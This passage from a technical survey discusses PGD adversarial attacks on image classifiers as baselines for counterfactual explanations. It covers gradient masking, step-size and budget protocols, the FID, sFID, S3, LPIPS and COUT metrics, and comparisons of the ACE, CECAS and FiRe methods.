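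PGD computes with fractions, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole multiple of 1/255. A single PGD step of 0.00155 is only 0.4 of that unit, so if the label flips after one step, rounding restores the factual image exactly and the flip disappears. Rounding would also erase an l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 150,528 values, because each value moves by only a third of a unit. Step sizes in whole multiples of 1/255 avoid the problem for l∞ attacks that start at the factual image.

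*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses PNG files instead of JPEG because lossy compression could weaken the attack. Resizing can weaken it more. Mahmood and colleagues found that shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 40 by 50 pixels and enlarging it again removed most of the attack, so they attacked the small image directly and made the enlargement part of the classifier. Because saving and resizing can change the result, it is safest to measure the flip rate on the saved files.

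### Success rates on undefended and robust classifiers

Robustness researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Most of their attacks count any wrong label as a success. If both searches are perfect, a targeted attack with the same budget can't succeed on more images than an untargeted one, so these figures don't measure how often an attack flips images to a chosen class, unless there are only two classes.

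Undefended classifiers retain very little accuracy under attack. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that FGSM with a budget of 0.1 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.48% to 17.09%, while PGD with ten steps of 0.01 reduced it to 2.00%. Both attacks can change a pixel by the same amount, so PGD's advantage comes from recomputing the gradient at each step. The paper calls these perturbations minimal, but 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the usual budget.

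*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests networks that assign a class to every pixel. Attacks at 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely, so their robustness varied too little to relate it to anything else. If a counterfactual paper runs PGD at 8/255 on an ordinary classifier, the flip rate should likewise be near 100%.

Robust classifiers, usually made robust by training on PGD images, are harder to attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. At 8/255, robust accuracy ranged from 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and from 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). On ImageNet at 4/255, it ranged from 26% to 64%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which uses a different selection of CIFAR-10 models, lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% for its best model.

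Larger budgets reduce these figures quickly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 have a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every image the same label.

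Extra steps have limited benefit. In Durgule's experiments, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes and added momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. The runs tended to get stuck below the highest loss that a better attack found. A high iteration count therefore does not prove that an attack is strong. Current papers often report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives results for PGD with 20 and 100 steps, each of size ε/10, and for AutoAttack.

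### Gradient masking

An l∞ budget of 255/255 lets every colour value change to any value in its range, so the ball contains every possible image, including all those of the target class. If an attack still fails, it is because the search did not find one of those images.

This happened in the paper-ballot study, where Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 trained to distinguish filled bubbles from empty ones. PGD at 255/255 failed on all test images. On a second version of the network, whose training data included borderline marks, PGD failed on 16.6%. If these runs used the step settings given above, no pixel could move by more than 0.031, whatever the budget. But AutoPGD, a variant that adapts its step size to the budget, failed as well. The table gives the share of correctly classified images on which the network kept its prediction under AutoPGD.

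| Training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

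With cross-entropy, the first network looks perfectly robust and the second appears to become more robust as the budget grows. Both results are false because of gradient masking, which means the attack's gradient is useless and the classifier seems harder to fool than it is.

The cause was numerical rounding. For one artificial borderline mark, ResNet-20's two logits (raw scores) were 49.2 and −48.6. The second class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the software rounded it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the vector for the correct label. Here that is [1, 0] − [1, 0] = [0, 0], so the attack never changes the image. For a similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was not zero. On the network trained with clear bubbles, all 1,000 clear test images had a zero gradient at the first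 step.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence.

A targeted attack should avoid this fault. With the other class as target, the difference is [1, 0] − [0, 1] = [1, −1], which gives a usable gradient if the software computes the loss from the logits rather than the rounded probabilities. So a counterfactual baseline has a practical reason to lower the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the original label, even with only two classes, where the two would seem equivalent. Masking from other causes, such as a random component in the classifier, can still affect a targeted attack.

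Three warning signs are easy to check: a success rate below 100% at ε = 255/255, a success rate that falls as ε rises, and FGSM beating PGD. The last occurred on the network trained with clear bubbles, where FGSM flipped every image at 255/255 and PGD flipped none. *Auto-ART* also compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks and sets a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy.

### Other losses, restarts and AutoPGD

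The most direct remedy is another loss. Croce and Hein show that cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by the same number changes no prediction, but it can make the gradient vanish. They propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{rival}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{third}}}$$

where $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit among the other classes, and $z_{\text{first}}$ and $z_{\text{third}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits of all. Rescaling affects the numerator and the denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same.

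The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. Many counterfactual tasks, such as "smiling" versus "not smiling", have only two. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator and used only the difference between the two logits (the "score difference" in the table). This was enough to bring every network they tested to 0% at 255/255.

An attack can also fail on part of an image because of its loss. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a network that estimates motion at every pixel. Plain PGD, which sums the errors over the whole image, reached the target motion in only some regions. With the same perturbation size and number of steps, the attack reached the target almost everywhere when each pixel's loss was weighted by how closely its estimated motion already matched the target.

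Restarts, of which Durgule used three, repeat the attack from different random points and keep the best result for each image. They help when a search gets stuck, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that a random start does not reliably fix zero gradients, because they can still occur after the first step.

AutoPGD, also by Croce and Hein, removes the choice of step size. It works as follows.

1. The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and each update includes some momentum.
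2. At fixed checkpoints, the attack reviews its progress. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size.
4. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far and continues from there.

Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 robust models. With cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but average robust accuracy was only slightly lower, at 54.00% compared with 54.84% for the strongest PGD version. Switching that PGD version to the DLR loss lowered the average to 50.47%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. The difference between losses could be much larger on individual models. AutoPGD left one CIFAR-10 classifier with 89.48%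 accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the targeted DLR loss.

They then ran the full AutoAttack set on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. If specialists in defences overestimate robustness this often, researchers who run PGD once with default settings for a counterfactual paper could easily do so too.

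However, AutoPGD is not necessarily the right baseline for an explanation method. It maximizes the loss within the ball rather than minimizing the change to the image, and its first steps can move many pixels straight to the edge of the ball.

### Three ways to set the budget

Using the same ε for every image measures how often a perturbation of that size can change the prediction. This suits comparisons between classifiers and makes results comparable with the robustness literature. But it is of little use for assessing any single explanation, because most edits on an undefended classifier will be larger than necessary.

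The second protocol is to find the smallest ε at which the attack changes each image's predicted label. It fits the idea of a counterfactual best, because this ε is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. Freiesleben points out that an edit that is close but not the closest shows that a change is sufficient for another label, but not that it is necessary.

If the attack succeeds at 8/255, a binary search needs only three more runs to find the smallest successful budget among 1/255, 2/255 and so on. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but not of one hampered by gradient masking. The results also have to include images that never flip, since averaging only the successes would make the classifier look more fragile than it is. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, minimises the perturbation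 size directly and could replace the repeated runs.

The third protocol sets PGD's budget for each photograph to the distance that the counterfactual method moved it. The comparison then shows what the method achieved that an attack of equal size did not. With the sizes equal, the two edits can differ only in direction. On a linear two-class model, the directions are also the same, apart from any effect of clipping, if the method is the gradient search that Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed and the budget is measured in l2.

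The attack size that matches a given edit depends heavily on the norm. Suppose an edit darkens hair covering 5% of a 224 by 224 portrait, lowering every colour value there by 0.5. An attack of the same size, spread evenly over the whole image, would change each value by the following amount under each norm:

| What is matched | Size of the hair edit | Change per value in the attack |
|---|---|---|
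| l∞ norm | 0.5 | 127.5/255 |
| l2 norm | 43.4 | 28.5/255 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 3,763 | 6.4/255 |

The first attack could destroy the portrait, while the third might be hard to notice. An undefended classifier would change its prediction long before PGD had used the larger budgets, so the attack has to continue after that change to match the sizes.

Researchers can compare methods at an equal score instead of an equal pixel distance. *Counter-DECEIVR* argues that no single setting is comparable across counterfactual methods, because each method can improve its COUT score by editing more strongly, at the expense of fidelity to the original. It therefore varies the editing strength of every method and compares COUT at equal FID. Researchers could include PGD in such a comparison by varying ε, though noise and visible edits may affect FID differently.

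For a paper that proposes an explanation method, the smallest ε and a matched budget are each more informative than a fixed budget. The unbounded attack of Jeanneret and colleagues follows none of these three protocols, because its distance penalty determines how much it changes the image.

### What a paper must report

"PGD with ε = 8/255" leaves most of the attack open, and even the symbol can mislead. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), ε is the step size, 0.0012, and δ is the limit, 0.03. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* has a compact notation for the norm, the budget and the number of steps, but it omits the step size, without which nobody can compute $T\alpha$. To repeat a PGD baseline, a reader needs to know:

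- the classifier, the image resolution and any resizing inside the attack
- the norm, ε, and whether ε applies before or after normalisation (if normalisation divides colour values by 0.25, a budget of 8/255 applied afterwards allows only 2/255 in the image)
- the protocol for choosing ε, and for a matched budget the distance it matches
- the step size, the number of steps and any rule for changing the step size
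- the starting point, the number of restarts and the random seed
- the loss, and how the researchers chose the target class
- the stopping rule, and whether the result is the first successful image, the last one or the one with the best loss
- the weight of any distance penalty
- the mask, if there is one, since fewer movable pixels make the same ε a smaller attack
- whether the flip rate comes from images rounded to 8 bits
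- which factual images the test includes, and how the averages treat failed attacks
- the software library, its version and the numerical precision

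## Benchmark tables: how attacks score on the metrics used for counterfactuals

Papers on counterfactual images usually compare methods in a table with one row per method and one column per score. Adding a row for PGD would take little work. On an undefended classifier, PGD would flip nearly every label, and its nearly invisible perturbations would probably do well on most of the other scores too, judging by their formulas.

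### FID and sFID

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. Inception, a network that classifies photographs, turns each image into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. If $\mu_F$ and $\Sigma_F$ are the mean and covariance of these features over the factual images, and $\mu_E$ and $\Sigma_E$ those over the edited ones, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_F-\mu_E\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_F+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_F\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big)$$

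A lower FID is better. Jeanneret and colleagues object that most pixels of a counterfactual are unchanged and dominate the result, so FID almost compares the images with themselves. A set of unedited photographs scores 0, and a set with nearly invisible perturbations should score close to that.

FID is also much less sensitive to damage that varies from image to image than to a texture that all the edited images share. Take a single feature that varies across the factual images with a standard deviation of 1. If an attack raises it by 0.1 in every image, the feature adds 0.01 to FID. If the attack instead adds independent random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean stays the same and the feature's standard deviation rises only to 1.005, which adds 0.000025.

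To remove the self-comparison, Jeanneret and colleagues propose sFID. They split the images into two halves, edit one half, and compute the FID between these edits and the factual images of the other half. They do this ten times and take the mean:

$$\mathrm{sFID}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathrm{FID}(E_i,F_i)$$

where $E_i$ contains the edits of one half and $F_i$ the factual images of the other.

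sFID never compares an edited image with its own original, but leaving the photographs unchanged still gives a very good score. Two random halves of one collection come from the same population, so edited images are unlikely to match the other half better than unedited ones do. The score for unedited photographs is above zero because two finite samples always differ a little. With $n$ images in each half, the squared difference between the means alone averages $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$. So sFID has a floor that depends on the number of images, and a nearly invisible attack should score close to it.

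### S3 and LPIPS

S3 and LPIPS compare each edited image with its own original. S3 uses SimSiam, a network that learns without labels to give similar encodings to different crops and recolourings of the same photograph. If $e(x)$ is the encoding of image $x$, then

$$S^3=\frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(x')\|}$$

An unedited image scores 1. A faint perturbation should score almost as much, since SimSiam's training makes it ignore far larger alterations.

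LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance despite its name, so lower is better. It compares the activations that the two images produce in several layers of a trained network:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x')_{hw})\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the vector of activations at position $(h, w)$ in layer $l$, scaled to length 1. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of similarity. An unedited image scores 0, and an invisible edit should score slightly more.

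Each of these scores depends on a neural network, and an attack on one network can partly work on another. PGD noise may therefore move the features of Inception or SimSiam further than random noise of the same size would. The effect should be small at budgets that are just enough to fool an undefended classifier, but an unbounded attack that runs long after the label changes could score noticeably worse.

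### COUT

COUT (counterfactual transition) tracks the prediction while the factual image turns into the edited one. The procedure inserts the edited pixels in batches, beginning with those that changed most, which gives a series of images from $x^{(0)}=x$ to $x^{(T)}=x'$. With $f_c$ as the probability of class $c$,

$$A_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{f_c(x^{(t)})+f_c(x^{(t+1)})}{2},\qquad \mathrm{COUT}=A_{y'}-A_y$$

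where $y$ is the original class and $y'$ the target. The score approaches 1 if the first few pixels already produce a confident prediction of the target class, and it is near −1 for an unedited image that the classifier confidently assigns to its original class.

An attack's benchmark result depends mainly on when the attack stops. Suppose a two-class model gives the factual image a score of −5 (a target probability of 0.7%), and each batch of inserted pixels raises that score by the same amount. Equal increases are a reasonable simplification for l∞ PGD because it changes many pixels by the same amount, which makes the order of insertion largely arbitrary. The benchmark result then depends only on the final score.

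| Final score | Target probability | COUT |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 73% | −0.56 |
| +5 | 99.3% | 0.00 |
| +20 | almost 100% | +0.60 |

All three edits flip the label and could be invisible. An l2 attack changes influential pixels more than others, so COUT inserts them first and is higher for the same final score.

COUT is thus the only one of the five scores on which an unedited photograph does badly, and an attacker can raise it by taking more steps. An unedited photograph also does badly on the flip rate, but PGD is designed to raise that rate.

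### ACE: PGD through a diffusion filter

The method of Jeanneret and colleagues, called ACE, provides some real numbers for attack-like images. Its first stage searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(F_\tau(x'),y')+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

where $L$ is again the cross-entropy loss and $F_\tau$ the diffusion filter. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, ACE adds noise up to level 5 of a 50-step schedule. This blurs fine detail but keeps the structure of the face.
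2. The diffusion model denoises the image in five steps, and the classifier computes its loss on the result.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and all five denoising steps to the pixels.
4. PGD takes one step on the pixels, and the cycle starts again with fresh noise.

A fine pattern that the diffusion model removes cannot lower the loss, so the gradient should point to changes that survive denoising. This protection is incomplete because PGD can attack the diffusion model and classifier together as one larger network.

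A distance penalty, rather than an epsilon budget, keeps the changes small. Its weight is 0.001 for the l1 distance (the sum of absolute changes) and 0.1 for l2, values that Jeanneret and colleagues chose by looking at the images. With sign steps, the l1 penalty works rather like a threshold. A changed colour value keeps moving away from the original by a full step only if the classifier's derivative pushes it that way and is larger than the penalty's, which is 0.001. Otherwise it moves back towards the original. This fits the observation that the l1 version makes sparser edits.

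The attack takes 50 steps, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the step size, so readers cannot calculate how much a pixel's value could change. The 25 steps mentioned in the supplement are the length of the shortened noise schedule for ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution face dataset. Using 25 as the number of classifier passes would halve the estimate of the attack's compute.

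Jeanneret and colleagues also tried C&W and plain gradient descent in place of PGD. Both produced meaningful changes and flipped labels as successfully as PGD, but needed twice as many iterations.

The second stage restores the parts of the image that did not have to change. ACE first makes a mask of the changed areas. It sums the absolute difference between the edit and the original over the colour channels, divides the result by its largest value, widens the changed areas with a 15 by 15 pixel square, and keeps everything above a threshold, usually 0.15 for faces. The diffusion model then repaints the masked area, starting from a noisy version of the edit. At each step, the noisy original replaces everything outside the mask.

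The mask only works if some pixels change more than others. When plain l∞ PGD has pushed every colour value to the edge of its budget, every pixel has changed by the same amount. Dividing by the largest change then puts every pixel above the threshold, so the mask covers the entire image, however small the budget.

### The unrefined edits

To see what the second stage adds, Jeanneret and colleagues scored the output of the first stage alone. They also passed it through the diffusion model once more without a mask, on either the shortened or the full noise schedule. These are the results on CelebA:

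| Version | Smile: FID | Smile: sFID | Smile: FR | Age: FID | Age: sFID | Age: FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined edit | 1.87 | 4.63 | 99.82% | 3.93 | 6.71 | 99.55% |
| Filtered again, shortened schedule | 8.31 | 10.30 | 99.97% | 7.10 | 9.09 | 99.77% |
| Filtered again, full schedule | 2.64 | 4.61 | 93.37% | 4.23 | 6.20 | 93.50% |
| Full method | 1.27 | 3.97 | 99.86% | 2.08 | 4.62 | 99.35% |

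The flip rate barely distinguishes the unrefined edits from the finished ones. FID and sFID favour the finished ones, but the unrefined edits would still score respectably in a benchmark. On "smile", they beat DiME, an earlier diffusion method by the same team, which has an FID of 3.17 and an sFID of 4.89. Yet the paper's illustrations of unrefined edits show artefacts that do not belong in a photograph.

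Jeanneret and colleagues take the table as confirmation that FID is biased, because the unrefined edits have a better FID than those filtered on the full schedule but a worse sFID. For "smile", the sFID is 4.63 for the unrefined edits and 4.61 for the filtered ones, a difference too small to be strong evidence without a measure of its variation. The difference for "age" is clearer, at 6.71 and 6.20, but the argument from the formula is more convincing than either result.

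A second table, for CelebA-HQ, gives S3:

| Image compared with the factual image | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined edit | 0.9927 | 0.9870 |
| Full method | 0.9876 | 0.9417 |
| DiME | 0.9396 | 0.9379 |
| Random other image | 0.4337 | 0.4337 |

Jeanneret and colleagues use this table to check S3 against a similarity score from a face-recognition network, and the two rank the images in the same order. This is a modest test, since there are only four entries and one is a random photograph. The first row is more interesting for a PGD baseline because the unrefined edits score better than the full method on both attributes. S3 gives an edit a better score for being close to the original, whether or not it has artefacts.

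All of these images are filtered attacks, not raw PGD. The main text describes the unrefined edit as the optimised image, while the supplement's pseudocode returns its filtered version. The main text's description fits the table better, since another pass through the filter changes FID considerably. Under either description, the attack had to work through the diffusion model. Without it, PGD could flip the label with a fainter change and might well score higher on S3, but the paper does not include a row for raw PGD.

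ACE's scores on road scenes are close to perfect. With the l1 penalty on the BDD100k data set, where the classifier chooses between "forward" and "slow down", S3 is 0.9970, FID is 1.02, COUT is 0.7451 and the flip rate is 99.9%. The changes are so small that Jeanneret and colleagues enlarge them for the reader, and some are traffic-light colours added to buildings. A viewer who finds them learns something about the classifier, but S3 does not show whether there is anything to find.

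The best evidence that ACE explains anything comes from a few experiments with photographs, not from the benchmark tables. Many of its edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so the team photographed a person without and with a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Other edits suggested that the classifier treats high cheekbones as a sign of smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These experiments used only a few photographs, but plain PGD noise would not have suggested either of them.

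### CECAS, and what counts as an unwanted change

CECAS, the method of Qiao and colleagues, keeps ACE's general design and changes the direction of the attack. A separate network divides the classifier's internal features into causal ones and spurious ones, which merely correlate with the label. An auxiliary classifier then predicts the label from the spurious features alone. If $z$ is its output for the factual image and $z'_t$ its output after $t$ steps, each PGD step becomes

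$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y')+\nabla_xL_S(z,z'_t))\big)$$

The penalty $L_S$ grows when the spurious features change. CECAS uses 50 iterations for faces and road scenes and 100 for ImageNet. It then applies a diffusion filter and a mask, as ACE does. The CECAS table of settings lists neither ε nor α, although both appear in the formula.

Qiao and colleagues report that flip rate and COUT fall as the weight of the penalty rises, and infer that many of the easier flips relied on spurious shortcuts. That inference seems right, but it is also an argument against the penalty, because the penalty would discourage useful edits like the beard that changed "blond" to "non-blond". They also criticise ACE for darkening women's chins when it edits their images to be classified as "old", and trace this to a correlation between beards and age among the men in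 the data. The dark patches look odd, but they may accurately show what the classifier learned.

The scores cannot resolve this, so the paper also has GPT-4o, a model that reads both images and text, rate the edits from 1 to 10 on validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. The final score is the mean of the four ratings, and CECAS beats the other methods on seven of eight tasks. The validity rating measures whether the change to the target is visually convincing, so an invisible perturbation should rate poorly on it. But such a perturbation could still get a high final score. An edit rated 1 for validity and 10 for everything else has a mean of 7.75, which is higher than CECAS's own score on five of the eight tasks. Reporting the validity rating separately would fix this problem.

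### One method, several sets of scores

A PGD row is only useful if the scores next to it are comparable, and ACE's scores vary a good deal between papers. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer diffusion method and lists ACE as a baseline. The following table shows ACE's scores on the "smile" task, with the l1 version for the two papers that distinguish between versions.

| Data set | Reported by | FR | FID | sFID | COUT |
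|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Jeanneret and colleagues | 99.86% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | Qiao and colleagues | 99.05% | 4.2 | 26.38 | 0.65 |
| CelebA | Zeng and colleagues | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.78 |
| CelebA-HQ | Jeanneret and colleagues | at least 95% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.55 |
| CelebA-HQ | Qiao and colleagues | 77.50% | 5.9 | 38.20 | 0.24 |
| CelebA-HQ | Zeng and colleagues | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.55 |

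Apart from the flip rate, the values in *FiRe* match those in the original paper, so they are probably not a replication. The measurements by Qiao and colleagues differ much more. Their sFID of 26.38 instead of 3.97 could result largely from a smaller test set, because the lowest attainable sFID rises as the number of images falls. Their flip rates for faces are all multiples of 0.05%, which would fit 2,000 images per task. For the ImageNet pairs they are multiples of 3.33%, which suggests as few as 30 images. FID usually uses 2,048 features, but a covariance matrix estimated from 30 images can describe variation in at most 29 directions. With so few images, CECAS's FID of 72.26 against ACE's 77.76 on one of these pairs would be weak evidence that CECAS performs better.

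Even the sign of COUT can differ between papers. For DiME on the CelebA-HQ "smile" task, Jeanneret and colleagues report 0.6495, the best value in their table, whereas Qiao and colleagues report −0.2797 and conclude that the classifier lacks confidence in DiME's edits. The settings probably differed. DiME flipped only 41% of these images with its default settings, and Jeanneret and colleagues had to strengthen its loss to reach 97%, while Qiao and colleagues report a flip rate of 90%. A researcher who adds PGD to a benchmark has to compute every row with the same images and code, because the error from comparing a PGD score with copied values could be larger than the differences between methods.

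### Stopping early improves FID and lowers COUT

*FiRe* offers unusually clear evidence on the stopping rule. The method adds noise to a photograph once, then improves the noisy image at that one noise level for up to 15 steps. After each step, a network predicts the clean image and the classifier evaluates it. The process stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Zeng and colleagues built the method up piece by piece on CelebA-HQ "smile":

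| Version | FR | FID | sFID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise level, no mask | 95.2% | 19.13 | 30.2 | 0.88 |
| With the mask of *MaskDiME* | 93.7% | 9.41 | 25.8 | 0.71 |
| With its own mask | 99.9% | 3.97 | 24.3 | 0.68 |
| With adaptive step strength | 99.9% | 3.47 | 22.9 | 0.66 |
| With early stopping | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.62 |

Each addition improves FID and sFID but lowers COUT. The version without a mask has the best COUT, even though its changes spread well beyond the mouth. Zeng and colleagues defend the finished method's lower COUT by arguing that a counterfactual should stop at the first sufficient change, which is hard to dispute. Their result also agrees with the PGD calculation above. An attack that stops at the decision boundary would score well on similarity and realism but poorly on COUT, and one that continues past it would lose some similarity and realism but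 improve its COUT.

For the same reason, a PGD baseline with a single stopping point can make an explanation method look better than it is. If PGD stopped at its first success while the explanation method aimed for a probability of 0.85 or more, comparing their COUT scores would mostly measure the difference in confidence. The attack should continue until it reaches the same target probability.

### Close and realistic edits that other classifiers reject

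Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how poorly such scores can reflect meaningful changes to an image. They generated 92,400 images for seven ImageNet classifiers, including an untrained network with random weights. Following Freiesleben, they count an edited image as a true counterfactual only if it actually belongs to the target class. Because there were too many images to inspect by hand, they checked whether the other classifiers also predicted the target class.

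In the standard setup, a diffusion model edits the image guided by two gradients, one from the classifier being explained and one from a robust classifier. The method uses the robust classifier's gradient but keeps it within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient. The table gives averages for five of the seven classifiers, on target classes that resemble the original, such as cheetah and leopard. The second column gives the range when the other trained classifiers evaluate the edited images.

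| Classifier to be explained | Flip rate | Other classifiers see the target | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

The FID values use only 64 features, so they are not comparable with those for ACE.

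Other classifiers recognise the edits made for the robust classifier most often, but these edits have the worst LPIPS and FID of the five classifiers' edits. The edits made for the untrained network have the best LPIPS, although that network has learned nothing to explain. A larger visible change worsens both scores, even when it is what turns the cheetah into a leopard.

Väth and colleagues then removed the robust gradient. ConvNeXt still assigned 83% of its edits to the target class, but the other trained classifiers did so for only 1% to 20%. Although the edits had become much more like adversarial examples, LPIPS, which measures closeness, improved from 0.29 to 0.25, and FID, which measures realism, worsened only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.97.

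The untrained network also exposes a fault in the standard setup. Its gradients carry no information about leopards, but the judges still found the target class in up to 23% of its edits, because the robust classifier had supplied the direction. Those edits explain the robust classifier instead of the untrained network. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that fails to flip the classifier being explained, which removes all of these.

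Agreement among classifiers is a convenient substitute for human judgement, but it can be misleading. Networks trained on the same photographs may agree because they share a shortcut, and a correct explanation of a fault peculiar to one network should produce low agreement. Väth and colleagues in effect acknowledge the second problem when they say that low agreement should reduce a user's trust in the classifier rather than count against the explanation method. The comparison is still useful because it shows that LPIPS can improve while the edits stop working on every other network.

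### The missing PGD row

The benchmark tables for ACE, CECAS and *FiRe*, and those of Väth and colleagues, have no row for plain PGD, although ACE and CECAS run PGD internally. They also have no row for unedited photographs, which would show the sFID floor for the test set. For still images, these papers therefore give only indirect evidence that an attack would score well on FID, sFID, S3 and LPIPS. That evidence comes from filtered attacks and from edits that other classifiers reject. Wang and colleagues made their PGD comparison on video clips.

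Goldwasser and Hooker favour attacks on the latent code of a generative model, which they call Counterfactual Attacks, over attacks on pixels. They also argue without a table that scores the two kinds of attack side by side.

If someone made that table, PGD would start with an advantage because it begins at the factual image. The generator-based search begins at a reconstruction that may already differ from that image in background or skin texture, and those differences would affect the explanation's LPIPS and S3 scores even before the search began. Scoring the unmodified reconstruction as well would separate the generator's errors from the changes that flipped the label.

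## Masked comparisons: attacks restricted to chosen pixels

Many counterfactual methods edit only part of a photograph, such as the mouth in a portrait or the coat of an animal. Ordinary PGD can change every pixel, so its edits differ from theirs in both location and appearance. Masked PGD can change only chosen pixels. If it is restricted to the region that the counterfactual method edits, any remaining advantage of that method must come from the content or size of its changes.

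### The masked update

The mask $M$ has a 1 for every colour value that the attack may change and a 0 for every value that it must leave alone. Masked PGD multiplies each step by the mask:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t-\alpha\,M\odot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(f(x_t),y'))\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. A frozen colour value starts at its original and receives a step of zero. Its distance from the original is therefore zero, so the projection does not move it, and it already lies between 0 and 1. The same is true at the next step, so every frozen value stays exactly equal to the original however long the attack runs. The gradient still depends on the whole picture, which means that the frozen pixels influence how the free ones move.

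This guarantee holds only if the mask also applies to any random starting noise, and resizing the result or saving it as a JPEG will still change the frozen pixels. Soft masks, which have values between 0 and 1, do not give the guarantee either. In the formula above, a mask value of 0.1 makes a colour value change a tenth as fast, so it can still reach the limit ε after ten times as many steps. If the code applies the mask before taking the sign, a value of 0.1 has no effect, because scaling the gradient by 0.1 does not change its sign.

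An l2 attack should mask the gradient before dividing it by its norm. If it divides first, a random mask that keeps 5% of the pixels would typically shorten each step to about 22% of its intended length.

Restoring the original pixels outside the mask after running ordinary PGD can flip a deep network's label back, because the changes inside the mask may only work together with those outside it. On a linear classifier, this procedure gives the same result as masked PGD with the same l∞ budget.

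### The three-pixel example with one free pixel

In the three-pixel example, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a starting score of −0.15, unmasked PGD flips the label at a budget of 0.05. If only the first pixel can change, PGD with the same budget moves it from 0.50 to 0.55. This raises the score by 0.10 to −0.05, so the label does not flip.

The smallest budget that works is now 0.15 divided by the total absolute weight of the free pixels:

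| Free pixels | Total absolute weight | ε must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.5 | 0.043 |
| First and second | 3 | 0.050 |
| First | 2 | 0.075 |
| Second and third | 1.5 | 0.100 |
| Second | 1 | 0.150 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.300 |

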